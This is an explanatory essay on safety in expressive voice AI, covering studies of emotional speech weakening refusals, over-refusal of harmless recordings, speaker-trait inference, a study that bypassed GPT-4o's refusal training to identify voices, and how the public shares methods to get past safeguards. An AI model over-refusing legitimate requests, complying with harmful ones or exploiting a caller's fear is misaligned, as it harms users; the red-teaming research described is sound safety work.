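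The largest failures came when the words were harmless but the voice signalled the risk, as when an angry speaker asks how to use a freshly sharpened knife. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as aware if it mentioned the anger and then either warned the user or declined. The best speech model did this 20% of the time. When the researchers wrote the emotion into the request as text, the best text model did so 89% of the time. For children's voices, the rates were 49% and 93%, and GPT-4o-Audio answered every child as it would an adult.

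The scoring is strict, since a model could tactfully calm an angry user without telling them they sound angry. But strict scoring does not explain the whole gap, because six of the eight models simply answered the angry speaker's question at least 60% of the time. Synthetic speech does not explain it either, since human recordings raised average awareness of emotion only from 5.5% to 8.5%. The leading models could usually identify the emotion or the child when asked directly. They had learned from text how to respond to an angry person with a knife, but they did not apply this when the anger was audible only in the speaker's voice.

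### Refusals when the user sounds emotional

A harmful request remains harmful whether the user is calm or upset, so a well-trained limit should hold in both cases. In October 2025, Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*. They took 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used text collection, and had a speech synthesiser read each one neutrally and in five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness). Each emotion came in three intensities, which made 8,320 recordings in total. The words and the speaker's characteristics stayed the same. The researchers remade any recording unless at least three trained listeners agreed on its emotion and intensity.

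They played the recordings to eight open models and two from Google's Gemini family. The non-refusal rate is the share of replies with no standard refusal phrase, such as "I am sorry". The unsafe rate is the share that GPT-4o judged to follow the instruction and give harmful information. The unsafe rate is more informative. The smaller of two models called SALMONN failed to refuse 87% of the time on average, but only 28% of its replies were unsafe, presumably because many were useless. For one emotion, the larger SALMONN had an unsafe rate of 81% and a non-refusal rate of 76%, so some of its replies must have included a refusal phrase and still given harmful information.

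The spread between emotions varied greatly from model to model:

| Model | Unsafe rate, text only | Lowest rate for any emotion | Highest rate for any emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7% | 21.7% | 34.2% |
| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 70.8% | 81.0% |
| Typhoon-audio | 45.2% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.2% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 1.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

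No single emotion was the most dangerous for all ten models. Intensity mattered as well. Feng and colleagues compared three levels of intensity, using the emotion that drew the most unsafe replies from each model. MiniCPM-o-2.6's rate of unsafe replies ranged from 3.5% (18 of 520) to 16.9% (88 of 520), while Qwen2.5-Omni's was the same at every level. The researchers conclude that one level is often the riskiest, but in their results it had the highest rate for only five of the ten models, so developers should test all three.

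The user's emotion is a secondary problem for a model with weak limits. SALMONN 13B was unsafe in more than 70% of cases however the user sounded. MiniCPM-o-2.6 is more worrying because it would have seemed quite safe in a test that used only written requests or calm speech. The best result, from Qwen2.5-Omni, shows that a model can accept emotional speech without becoming noticeably less safe. All ten models are now old, and the recordings were synthetic, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The study also tested only how the user's voice affected the content of the replies, not whether the models' own voices were menacing or seductive.

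### Training a model to act on what it hears

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ParaBridge*, tried to close the gap between recognising a cue and acting on it. They noticed that Qwen3-Omni, an open speech model, behaved better when its instructions included a reminder to attend to the speaker's voice and the background. Its awareness score rose from 14.6% to 29.0% on the tasks in VoxSafeBench, which several of them had also worked on. But a reminder competes with other instructions and can lose its effect in a long conversation, so they trained the model to behave as if the reminder were always there.

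The model answers a spoken request without the reminder. At each token in that answer, the method compares p, the model's probabilities for the next token without the reminder, with q, its probabilities with the reminder. Training reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The divergence is zero when p and q match. The method needs no human-written example answers and no outside judge to score the model's answers.

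Training on 1,000 recordings raised the score without the reminder to 40.3%. Awareness of emotion rose from zero to 56%, even though the recordings all concerned children, either as speakers or in the background. When the model that supplied q received a transcript and a written description of the voice instead of the audio, the score reached only 29.2%, which suggests that a description leaves out something a model can learn from the sound.

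More caution often makes a model less helpful, so Wang and colleagues also tested requests with the same words but no worrying cue, such as an adult asking the question a child had asked. The trained model raised a false alarm on 3.4% of these requests, compared with 6.1% for the untrained model with the reminder. False alarms were most common, at 7.3%, when the speaker sounded emotionally neutral. Scores on three tests of general ability changed by less than half a percentage point.

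The gain in safety therefore seems to have reduced helpfulness only slightly, at least on these measures, none of which tests whether the model will still play a frightening character. The improvement was also uneven. Awareness of a child's voice reached only 18%, and average awareness of child-related cues in the last turn of three-turn conversations was 7.9%. A second model, MiMo-Audio, improved by only a few points. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that better attention to vocal cues can reduce child-safety failures even without training on that task, which supports the general approach.

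### GPT-Live's evaluations

Developers also have to test whether training worked in the product. When OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026, it reported two new sets of voice tests comparing GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini with the corresponding models behind Advanced Voice Mode. In the tests, the new models could pass difficult work to OpenAI's other models, as they can in ChatGPT, so the scores are for the combined system.

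OpenAI drew the production prompts from real conversations, using audio from people who had agreed to share it. It took steps to remove personal information and chose cases in which Advanced Voice Mode had not yet given ideal replies. For the synthetic prompts, it generated difficult requests from its safety policies and converted them to speech to cover situations too rare to find in real use. Both sets are deliberately hard, so their scores do not estimate how often GPT-Live goes wrong in everyday conversation.

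The new models did at least as well as their predecessors in every category on the synthetic prompts, and generally did so on the production prompts, with two exceptions. GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the mini model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI calls both regressions slight and reports that neither is statistically significant.

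That means chance could plausibly explain the falls, but it does not show that the models are equally good. If the scores are proportions of acceptable replies, failures on emotional reliance rose by half, from 12% to 18%. With independent samples, a difference of that size would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only with about 270 prompts per model, so a smaller test could easily miss a real decline. The prompts should also have favoured GPT-Live. They were picked because the old model did poorly on them, and a new model that is no better overall will tend to look better on such cases. The fall in the emotional reliance score is therefore worth testing with more prompts.

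OpenAI thinks the two sets, synthetic prompts and real conversations, complement each other. Good results on synthetic prompts suggest that safety training carries over to speech when the risk is clear. Real conversations are longer and more ambiguous, and some users keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe replies. The only declines OpenAI mentions were in the real conversations.

It is also unclear whether the graders heard the model's replies. OpenAI describes the production test as transcribing the audio, generating the model's reply and evaluating that reply, but does not mention anyone listening to it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said it scored only the text of replies, except where the sound itself was at issue, as in voice cloning. It also warned that a transcript misses sound effects and unexpected changes of voice.

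If the graders of GPT-Live judged only the words, the emotional-reliance score leaves out much of what an expressive voice adds. Depending on the tone, "Of course I'll be here tomorrow" can reassure a lonely user or plead with her to come back. The score would also leave out a disappointed sigh when she says goodnight, or a murmur that encourages her to keep talking. And if the models received a transcript of her speech instead of the recording, the production test could not show whether they detected that she was crying. The models did receive the synthetic prompts as audio, but that does not show how their replies sounded. OpenAI's human testers also tested the models for emotional reliance, and they may have heard problems that the scores missed.

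### Over-refusal

Over-refusal was already common before developers tried to limit how models speak. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 0.81 in text and 0.82 in audio for avoiding over-refusal, meaning it wrongly refused almost one legitimate request in five. Audio made little difference, but the audio tests used text converted to speech, whose sound gave the model no extra reason to comply.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines speech that seems harmful by itself with background sound that makes it harmless, such as a stage show or an emergency response. Its main test has 500 recordings in 50 scenes. In a sample of 50, human judges considered 92% of the utterances harmful when heard alone and 95% of the complete recordings harmless.

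The twelve models tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of the harmless recordings. The average refusal rate across models was 49% for shows and 28% for emergencies, though GPT-Audio refused 59% of the emergency recordings. Categories had only about eight scenes each on average, so these figures depend a good deal on which scenes the researchers chose, but models refused harmless recordings in every category.

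Yang and colleagues also played the same speech without the background, when refusing was usually right. They report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful recordings refused and the share of harmless ones answered. Working backwards from that score gives the refusal rates for harmful speech:

| Model | Refused harmful speech | Refused the same speech in a harmless scene |
|---|---|---|
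| Qwen2-Audio | 83% | 18% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 83% | 66% |
| GPT-Audio | 42% | 43% |
| MiMo-Audio | 41% | 18% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite refused far more harmless recordings than Qwen2-Audio and caught no more harmful ones. GPT-Audio refused at almost the same rate with or without the background audio, so it appeared to ignore it. Over-refusal therefore does not always make a model safer, and some models could become more helpful without becoming less safe if they learned to use the context.

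The remedies tested support this only in part. Adding a written description of the background lowered over-refusal in every model. Telling GPT-Audio to reason about the whole scene before answering reduced its over-refusal from 43% to 18%. Adjusting the internal signals associated with refusal made the models refuse fewer harmful requests as well as fewer harmless ones. A system prompt that stressed safety increased over-refusal, and some models then refused every harmless recording in a category.

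*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why text models refuse harmless requests. Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns to associate refusal with everything those requests have in common, including harmless phrasing. In speech, a raised voice or a sob could become such a trigger if it appeared mainly in the harmful examples. There is little sign of this yet. In AOR-Bench, changing the speaker's emotion had small and inconsistent effects on refusals. But training against menace and feigned distress could create the problem, because it would add many examples that pair strong emotion with refusal.

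Limits on strong emotion would most hurt people who need it for a good reason. A writer of radio drama needs a villain who sounds dangerous. A trainee counsellor needs a client who sobs, falls silent and perhaps begs her not to end the session, so that she can learn to end it kindly. The exercise combines feigned distress with pressure to stay, but the trainee asked for both and can stop whenever she likes. A developer could allow this by limiting emotion according to whom it targets. The simulated client may beg the counsellor she is playing to stay, but when the trainee herself says she has to go, the model should drop the role and let her leave.

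In crisis support, the emotion comes mostly from the user. Someone who is crying and talking about suicide may use the same words as a forbidden request, and a refusal could leave them alone when they most need help. A reply in a flat voice might do almost as much damage, even if it included the right telephone number. A developer who counts refusals from transcripts would record that reply as a success, and would do the same for a counselling exercise in which the model plays a sobbing client but sounds cheerful, because transcripts omit tone of voice.

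## What a voice model may infer about the speaker

A caller rings a taxi company, and a voice model answers. The caller sounds young, frightened and out of breath, and asks for a car to the station. She may be a girl running away from someone, or a thirty-year-old woman with a high voice who has just come down four flights of stairs and is about to miss her train.

### Hearing, adapting, stating and acting

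The model can do four different things with the way she sounds, and a mistake costs more in some of them than in others.

| Act | What it means | In the taxi call | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing a cue | The sound of the voice leaves a trace in the model | The model could report her fear if someone asked | Nothing has happened yet |
| Adapting to it | The model changes how it talks during the call | It slows down and asks whether she is all right | She says she is fine and books the car |
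| Stating a conclusion | The model tells someone what it thinks about her | "You sound like a frightened child" | She is insulted or alarmed |
| Storing or acting on it | The conclusion outlasts the call or decides something for her | It writes "minor, anxious" on her account, or refuses the booking | She may never learn why she got no car |

A voice model can act on an inference about a speaker without telling her. If it refuses a caller's car booking because of her voice but blames a shortage of cars, she can't dispute the inference because she doesn't know about it. Passing her to a human dispatcher is a borderline case. It counts as acting because it decides something for her, but she can still explain herself to the dispatcher.

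### Block's case for hearing distress

Block, the company behind Dessa, argues that a voice system deaf to emotion is dangerous. Financial Express' *Why Jack Dorsey’s new voice AI is taking over social feeds* reports its researchers' example of a person in serious pain, talking to a voice AI that "has no idea and just keeps going". Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A voice can reveal pain or fear that the words leave out.
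2. Sometimes this should change what the system does, for example by making it stop.
3. Today's leading systems cannot hear it.
4. Missing it becomes more dangerous as AI systems gain power and independence.
5. Therefore a model that hears emotion is safer than one that does not.

The claim about power and independence, from NDTV Profit's account of Block's reasoning, is plausible. A model that controls a patient's exercise machine could injure her by carrying on, whereas one that books taxis would do little damage. Voices also carry useful information. For instance, researchers have found that a caller's distress during an emergency call is associated with how the patient fares.

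Recent tests suggest that several of today's systems detect distress quite well but do not respond to it. This casts doubt on the claim that they cannot hear, which Dessa's website makes about the most powerful models, according to The Indian Express. The News International's *Block’s Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* reports a milder version of the claim, that these models are nearly deaf to emotion.

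*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested each of four commercial voice systems in three roles: an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, a bank officer checking an $8,400 transfer, and a recruiter signing up volunteers for a food drive. In each role, a simulated caller began with the same words in one of two deliveries. The person on the emergency line said everything was fine, either calmly or while crying. The bank customer sounded calm or frightened, and the volunteer sounded sincere or sarcastic.

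Over five runs of each version, every system ended the call with the crying person every time. The systems approved 19 of the 20 transfers that a speaker authorised in a frightened voice, and they enrolled every sarcastic volunteer.

The researchers played the opening clips again and asked each system whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus could usually tell. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus made no mistakes in 20 attempts at each clip. A text model that saw only the words never guessed distress or fear, so the voice models' answers must have come from the sound. Qwen3.5 Omni Flash was the exception, calling the bank customer frightened every time, even when she was calm. In VoxSafeBench, Wang and colleagues also found this gap between recognizing an emotion and acting on it.

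Telling the systems to listen helped in the bank scenario. The table shows how many of the five transfers each system declined to approve.

| System | Frightened caller, no extra instruction | Frightened, told to notice the voice | Frightened, also told not to rely on words alone | Calm, same full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
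| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With the full instruction, the systems delayed 15 of 20 frightened transfers and 4 of 20 calm ones. The milder instruction may make a system more likely to escalate transfers from all speakers, as it did with GPT Realtime 2, which also escalated three of the five calm transfers.

On the emergency line, the instructions mostly changed what the systems said. The systems mentioned the caller's distress more often but still ended the call in 39 of 40 runs.

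These experiments used six synthetic opening clips, so 20 attempts at one clip show how consistently a system judges that clip but little about how it would judge others. Human listeners also heard the emotion in 4 of 15 judgments of the neutral clips. The pattern across four systems is still clear enough to weaken Block's argument, which also depends on a model that detects distress doing something useful about it. In Block's demonstrations, Dessa asks a distant speaker to come closer and answers news of a surprise trip to Paris with what sounds like tearful gratitude. These responses show Dessa adapting to what it hears, but whether it would stop for someone in pain is unknown because Block has published no evaluation.

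### Wrong guesses, profiles and persuasion

The taxi model may be wrong about the caller. Bartelds and colleagues tested this with accents. They had five synthetic voices read English passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, and asked each system where the speaker sounded like they were from.

| Speaker's accent | Correct answers by Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Indian | 13 |
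| Australian | 10 |
| French | 10 |
| Nigerian | 2 |
| Mandarin | 0 |

This was the best of the four systems. GPT Realtime 2 was right at most once in 15 attempts for any speaker. It usually named the country mentioned in the passage and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recording. Human listeners, choosing from a list, were right in 19 of 25 judgments.

Judging age from voice was no easier. When older-sounding voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 attempts, although it was instructed to go by the voice. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gave an adult age in 19 of 40. The passages were meant to mislead, so the systems would probably do better in ordinary calls, where words and voice tend to match. But they might still judge the taxi caller to be young because she mentions school, and claim that her voice sounded young.

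All of this was in English. OpenAI tested GPT-4o with its own preset voices and with 27 English-speaking voices from many countries, and found that the model performed slightly but not significantly worse on the varied voices. The test measured how well the model answered questions, not how well it recognised fear or age. Gamble writes in the newsletter article *Beyond Words* that the models closest to understanding tone work best in English and a few other languages with plenty of data. A voice model may well be worse at recognising fear in a caller speaking Tamil, though how much worse is an open question.

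Ignoring a caller's voice is arguably also a guess, because it treats every caller as a calm adult. Asking "Are you all right?" takes two seconds, and failing to ask could be disastrous. These are good reasons for a model to adapt its replies to how the caller sounds, but a company should demand much better evidence before its model calls the police or refuses a booking, because a false alarm in those cases does real harm.

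Profiling is a danger even when the guesses are right. A taxi company could record how each customer sounds and learn over a year who is often drunk, ill or anxious. It could promise not to keep such records, but customers couldn't check, and they can't turn off their voices as they could a camera.

The company could also use her fear against her, because the cue that should make the model gentler also suggests that she will accept double the usual fare. Public Citizen's *OpenAI Should Suspend Voice Mode* warned that human-like voice systems could manipulate consumers' choices and invade their privacy. The group was objecting to how ChatGPT sounded, but a model that can also detect reluctance or panic has more information that could be used to manipulate the speaker.

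It is hard to enforce a rule that lets a voice model detect fear but forbids it to charge a frightened caller double for a taxi. The transcript would contain only an ordinary request and an ordinary price, so an auditor would have to order the same taxi in the same words, in calm and frightened voices, and compare the fares.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o in 2024

In its August 2024 account of GPT-4o, OpenAI focused on what the model said about speakers. It defined "ungrounded inference" as drawing conclusions that audio alone could not establish, such as a speaker's race, occupation, religion, personality or intelligence. "Sensitive trait attribution" covered conclusions that audio could plausibly establish, such as accent or nationality. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to make ungrounded inferences and to hedge about sensitive traits, for example by saying that someone sounds as if they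 have a British accent.

Grouping nationality with accent is odd, since many people with Nigerian accents are British citizens. OpenAI's examples for the two categories also leave out age and emotion, so they give little guidance about the taxi caller.

The released model handled these questions correctly 84% of the time, up from 60% for an early version. The score combines refusals with hedged answers, so it does not show which of the two the model got wrong. It also does not measure whether the model's guesses about accents were right.

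OpenAI tested speaker identification separately. It barred GPT-4o from naming people from their voices, but let it answer if the words identified the person or if someone was quoting a famous line. GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests it should have refused, up from 83%, and answered 83% of those it should have answered, up from 70%.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its testers had tested GPT-Live for identifying speakers and inferring their sensitive traits. It published no scores for either, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new models do better than GPT-4o.

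### What GPT-4o could still infer

A model that refuses to identify a speaker still has the ability to do so. In *The Model Hears You*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this ability remained in GPT-4o. They collected recordings of 12 public figures from videos published after the model's training data ended, and discarded clips whose transcripts were enough to identify the speaker. They then used instructions that bypassed the model's refusal training.

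GPT-4o now refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the requests, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it named Donald Trump correctly every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time and the poet Ocean Vuong 11.5% of the time. OpenAI's 98% figure may be right for the requests it tested, but GPT-4o usually answered when people tried to get around its refusals.

He and colleagues also made the kind of comparison the taxi auditor would need. They had 43 synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked three models whether to promote the speaker. GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones. For a makeup salesperson, the figures were 45% and 26%.

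This is weaker evidence of sex bias than it looks. The construction result was 13 of 20 men and 8 of 23 women, Qwen2-Audio favoured women for both jobs, and some variations of the test found little or no bias. The results are better evidence that the voice affected the decision at all. A cascade would have removed that source of variation because the transcripts would have been identical.

In their last experiment, He and colleagues simulated a law office whose rules forbade the model to infer emotions. Actors read neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. GPT-4o refused to name the emotion in 43% of the 174 recordings, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio never refused. When given only the transcript, GPT-4o and Gemini refused every time. The two models that never refused the recordings were also unreliable. Gemini recognised 93% of the happy recordings but 28% of the angry ones, while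 Qwen2-Audio recognised 55% of the happy and 97% of the angry.

### Least privilege

He et al. conclude that developers should limit what a model receives and rely less heavily on refusals. They borrow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described for computer systems in 1975. It holds that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the microphone. Likewise, each deployment of an audio model should receive only the vocal information its task requires.

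A taxi company that only needs an address and a time can use a cascade, whose language model receives only text and so can't detect that a caller sounds young or afraid. A pronunciation tutor needs the speaker's vowels and intonation, but not their identity. He and colleagues suggest altering pitch and other identifying features before the audio reaches the model.

Developers could also train the model to use audio tokens selectively. In the Mimi codec, for example, the first token in each frame mostly carries the meaning, so the model could follow instructions from that token and use the other seven only for tasks that need them. Developers could also disguise the voices in the training data, which would give the model fewer chances to learn which name goes with a voice. Preference training could reward answers based on the transcript whenever the words are enough.

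Many public benchmarks reward a model for recognising emotion, age or sex, whatever the setting. He and colleagues argue that benchmarks should mark where such inferences are unwanted or illegal, and should check whether a speaker's voice affects a model's answers without the model saying so, as in the promotion test. They also ask companies to publish their safety tests so that others can run them.

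Removing cues has drawbacks. If the caller really is running away from someone, the taxi company's cascade cannot detect it. Cascades also tend to respond more slowly. Disguising a voice without damaging the rest of the speech signal is difficult because fear and identity both affect pitch, and earlier systems for private transcription lost accuracy. He and colleagues describe using voice disguise with audio language models as unexplored.

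A company might compromise by running a small separate detector that sends the language model one message, "the caller may be in distress", and discards the recording. The model would then receive no information about the caller's accent or identity, but it would also lose detail. The detector would be a nuisance if it often misclassified breathlessness as terror.

The main disagreement with Block is about whether anyone can know in advance which calls need a system that hears emotion. Emergencies do happen on taxi lines. But the systems that Bartelds and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from hearing distress unless someone told them how to respond, and the same sort of access had already let GPT-4o identify people by their voices. For an ordinary booking line, least privilege, which gives a system only the access its task requires, is currently the better default. An emergency line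 needs access to the sound of the caller's voice, along with tests of how the system responds to crying.

### The law on voiceprints and emotion

Privacy law may apply to the ability to recognise a person by voice, even if nobody uses it. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, with damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one. A plain recording is not a voiceprint. But He and colleagues point to *Delgado v. Meta* (2024), in which a federal court let a claim proceed because Meta allegedly had the capacity to identify people by voice, whether or not it had done so. They consider it unsettled whether a model that recognises voices legally contains voiceprints.

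Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition has applied since February 2025 and covers systems regardless of their accuracy.

If the breathless caller is one of the taxi company's drivers, this prohibition bars the company from using a model to rate his fear in order to judge his performance. The safety exception may apply if the company uses the model to check whether he is safe to drive. The prohibition does not cover a caller who is a customer.

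Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal but regulated. Article 50(3) requires a company that uses an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some law enforcement. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. Annex III also classes such systems as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those high-risk duties to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. So in December 2026 the taxi company has to tell its customers if it uses such a system, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply.

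The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, and Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Noticing that the caller is out of breath would probably fall outside the definition, while concluding that she is frightened could fall within it. Block's example, a user in serious pain, also seems to fall outside it. It is less clear whether inferring emotions is the "purpose" of a general voice assistant that only softens its tone.

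The developer of a general model often does not know whether a customer will use it in an office, a school or a taxi company. According to He and colleagues, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines say the Commission expects such developers to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, give customers clear documentation and take appropriate measures when they learn of misuse.

The double fare is a harder case. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, in ways that distort their behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Overcharging a frightened child certainly exploits her, but a court might not consider one expensive taxi ride significant harm.

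## How public access changes the risk

A developer can choose its testers, tell them what to look for and ask them afterwards what they did, but it can do none of this with the public. Once anyone can use an expressive voice model, far more people try to make it break its limits. They have different reasons for trying, and they tell each other what worked.

### Four people who want a scream

Suppose a developer has trained a voice model not to scream, and four people try to make it scream anyway.

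Curious testers want to see what happens. They may have read that the model refuses, or they may doubt that they are talking to a machine at all. One scream or one clear refusal usually satisfies them, so a reliable trained limit is enough. If they find a fault, they could help the developer by reporting it, but if reporting is difficult, they will probably post it online instead.

Performers, often streamers, want clips that people will watch. A plain refusal makes a dull clip, so they keep going until something odd happens, and a malfunction is as useful to them as a scream. Closing their accounts may only give them a better story. Their viewers will copy whatever they find, so the developer's best hope is to make failures boring, for example with a live check that stops a garbled reply and plays a short neutral message.

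Determined misusers want a generated scream for a specific purpose, perhaps to frighten someone's parents over the phone. They will spend hours on it and pay for access, or switch to another product if this one is too much trouble. Refusals, live checks and account closures slow them down, but usage rules don't, because these users already intend to break the rules. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* briefly mentions a line of research on deliberate attacks against audio models, and a developer should assume that some attempts will succeed.

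The vulnerable user has talked to the voice every night for a month and wants it to scream to prove that it minds when he leaves. He means no harm, but he may be as persistent as the misuser, so software that counts repeated attempts could treat them alike. Closing his account would help him less than a gentle refusal, a clear statement that the voice is an AI, and a suggestion of someone to talk to. An age limit may not help him either. Virginia's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found documented emotional harms correlated with chatbots among adults as well as minors, though it calls the scientific evidence on minors limited.

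The developer often can't tell from a single request which of the four is speaking. The speaker's later behavior is more informative, but on a service without accounts the developer may not be able to connect one session with the next.

### Why rare failures turn up after release

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 ends in a failure. If p is the chance that a conversation fails, then 1 − p is the chance that it goes well, and (1 − p)^n is the chance that n conversations all go well. The chance of at least one failure in n conversations is therefore

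1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each conversation, a developer who runs 500 test conversations has a 4.9% chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 50,000 conversations, the chance that it occurs at least once is 99.3%, and the average number of failures is five. Even a careful developer will therefore probably learn of the fault from the public.

A test with no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. After 500 conversations without a failure, the developer can rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, or one in 170, at the 95% confidence level. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the developer would need about 30,000 conversations. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. This is a lot for a company like Nuance Labs, founded by two former Apple researchers,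 which had raised $10 million, according to Upstarts Media's *This Seattle Startup Is Building The First Emotional AI*. Software can simulate users, but it will mostly try things that somebody has already thought of.

On a large service, even very rare failures happen often. If each of the more than 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT in a week had one conversation, and one conversation in 10,000 failed, there would be more than 15,000 failures a week.

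The formula assumes that every conversation has the same chance of failing, independent of the results of the others. Real users break this assumption in at least two ways.

A persistent user learns from each refusal. If every attempt had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 1%. If learning raises the chance per attempt to one in 50, that figure rises to about 87%. In general, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. VoxSafeBench gives some idea of how quickly p can rise, since most of the models it tested failed under sustained pressure over several turns.

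When users share methods for getting past safeguards, one person's discovery can help others succeed. If someone posts a request that works half the time and ten people each try it once, at least one of them will almost certainly get past the safeguards.

Copying also makes a period without failures after release less reassuring. Suppose failures still average one in 10,000 conversations, but come in batches of 100 because people copy each discovery. The chance of seeing any failure in 50,000 conversations is then about 5%, compared with 99% if failures were independent, because that many conversations contain only 0.05 batches on average. When a batch does occur, the developer has to deal with 100 failures at once.

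How often safeguards fail for the average user is also a poor guide to how often they fail for a skilled tester. A tester who chooses difficult requests may find failures in 500 conversations that ordinary users would find only after many thousands.

### Emma and the letter A

Nuance Labs released Emma, an avatar with a voice and a moving face, on 9 November 2026. It runs on the company's full-duplex model, Nuplex 1.0. Skinner (2026), in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, reports that adults in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Canada could talk to it in English through a web browser. The company excluded residents of four American states and Quebec. Visitors did not need an account, which makes Emma easy to try but means Nuance Labs cannot block someone by closing their account. The company would also struggle to tell whether twenty strange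 requests came from twenty people or from one.

*Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (Nuance Labs, 2026) reports that the first people to talk to Emma found it amazing and a little unsettling. The company describes both the avatar and the API as deliberately limited, "even annoyingly so". It says Emma never claims to be human. Nuance Labs also refuses API customers' instructions to make a persona claim to be human or pose as a real person or company. These rules address deception, the most obvious danger of a realistic face and voice.

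The company also published a list of things Emma does badly. IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter* reports that these include counting the letters in a word, coping with background noise and interpreting what the camera sees. Emma may also interrupt people or miss conversational cues, and its lip movements and gaze can look unnatural. Creative Bloq's *Think you're talking to an AI bot?* adds that Emma can't sing. People asked it to anyway, and Courtney Goffney, the actress who licensed her face and voice for Emma, told Skinner that her favourite clip shows a man asking the avatar for a verse of the rap song "Get Low".

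The public began testing Emma within days. By 16 November, the actor Isaac W. Joseph had posted a video in which Emma would not acknowledge having the face of a Black woman. He called this suspicious, Black Enterprise reports. Goffney later explained that she had made her race, religion and politics off limits for the avatar. If that is why Emma refused, a limit meant to protect Goffney made Joseph suspicious.

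Kai Cenat, a popular American streamer, talked to an avatar named Emma with his camera on. The avatar correctly named the colour of his hoodie and described what he was doing. He jokingly asked whether it had hacked into his database, and called it a demon. He got his clip while the product was working as intended.

Emma became famous for a failure shown in a video of about 80 seconds, which began to circulate on X around 30 November. According to Hindustan Times, the woman who recorded it wanted to know whether she was talking to a human or an AI. She asked Emma to say the letter A 100 times without pausing. Emma joked about the number and asked what it would get in return, then agreed and began at a steady pace. After 30 to 40 repetitions, the letters blurred together. The voice broke into shrieks and something like hysterical laughter, and the mouth and eye movements no longer matched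 the sound.

Nobody outside the company knows why. Antonio Tabet, who shared the clip, suggested that too much repetition destabilises voice models. Others guessed that laughter was the model's quickest way to get through so many A's. Tabet's idea seems more plausible. If Nuplex predicts each moment of sound from the moments before it, as Moshi does, a small distortion could grow as the model continues from its own output. Few people say the same letter 100 times in ordinary conversation, so the training recordings probably contained few examples of it.

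Nuance Labs had not confirmed a cause when IBTimes UK reported on the clip in December. Skinner also asked the company for comment, but her article quotes no reply.

Emma's failure was one of robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly when it receives unusual input. This differs from a harmful capability, which gives a user the means to hurt somebody. The woman asked for something harmless, and the result was useless to a criminal. A scammer would need a frightened voice that starts on cue, says the right words and stops when the victim asks a question, whereas the clip shows a model losing control of its voice.

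The clip also doesn't show how often this happens. People shared this conversation because it went wrong, and would probably not have shared one in which Emma recited 100 A's and then asked what to do next. With enough visitors, even a fairly reliable product will eventually produce a frightening video.

But the shrieking in the clip apparently continued without any live check cutting it off, which raises a question about Emma's safeguards. A check that read only a transcript might have missed it. Nuance Labs would need to check the sound itself to catch this failure, and the same check might catch a deliberate scream.

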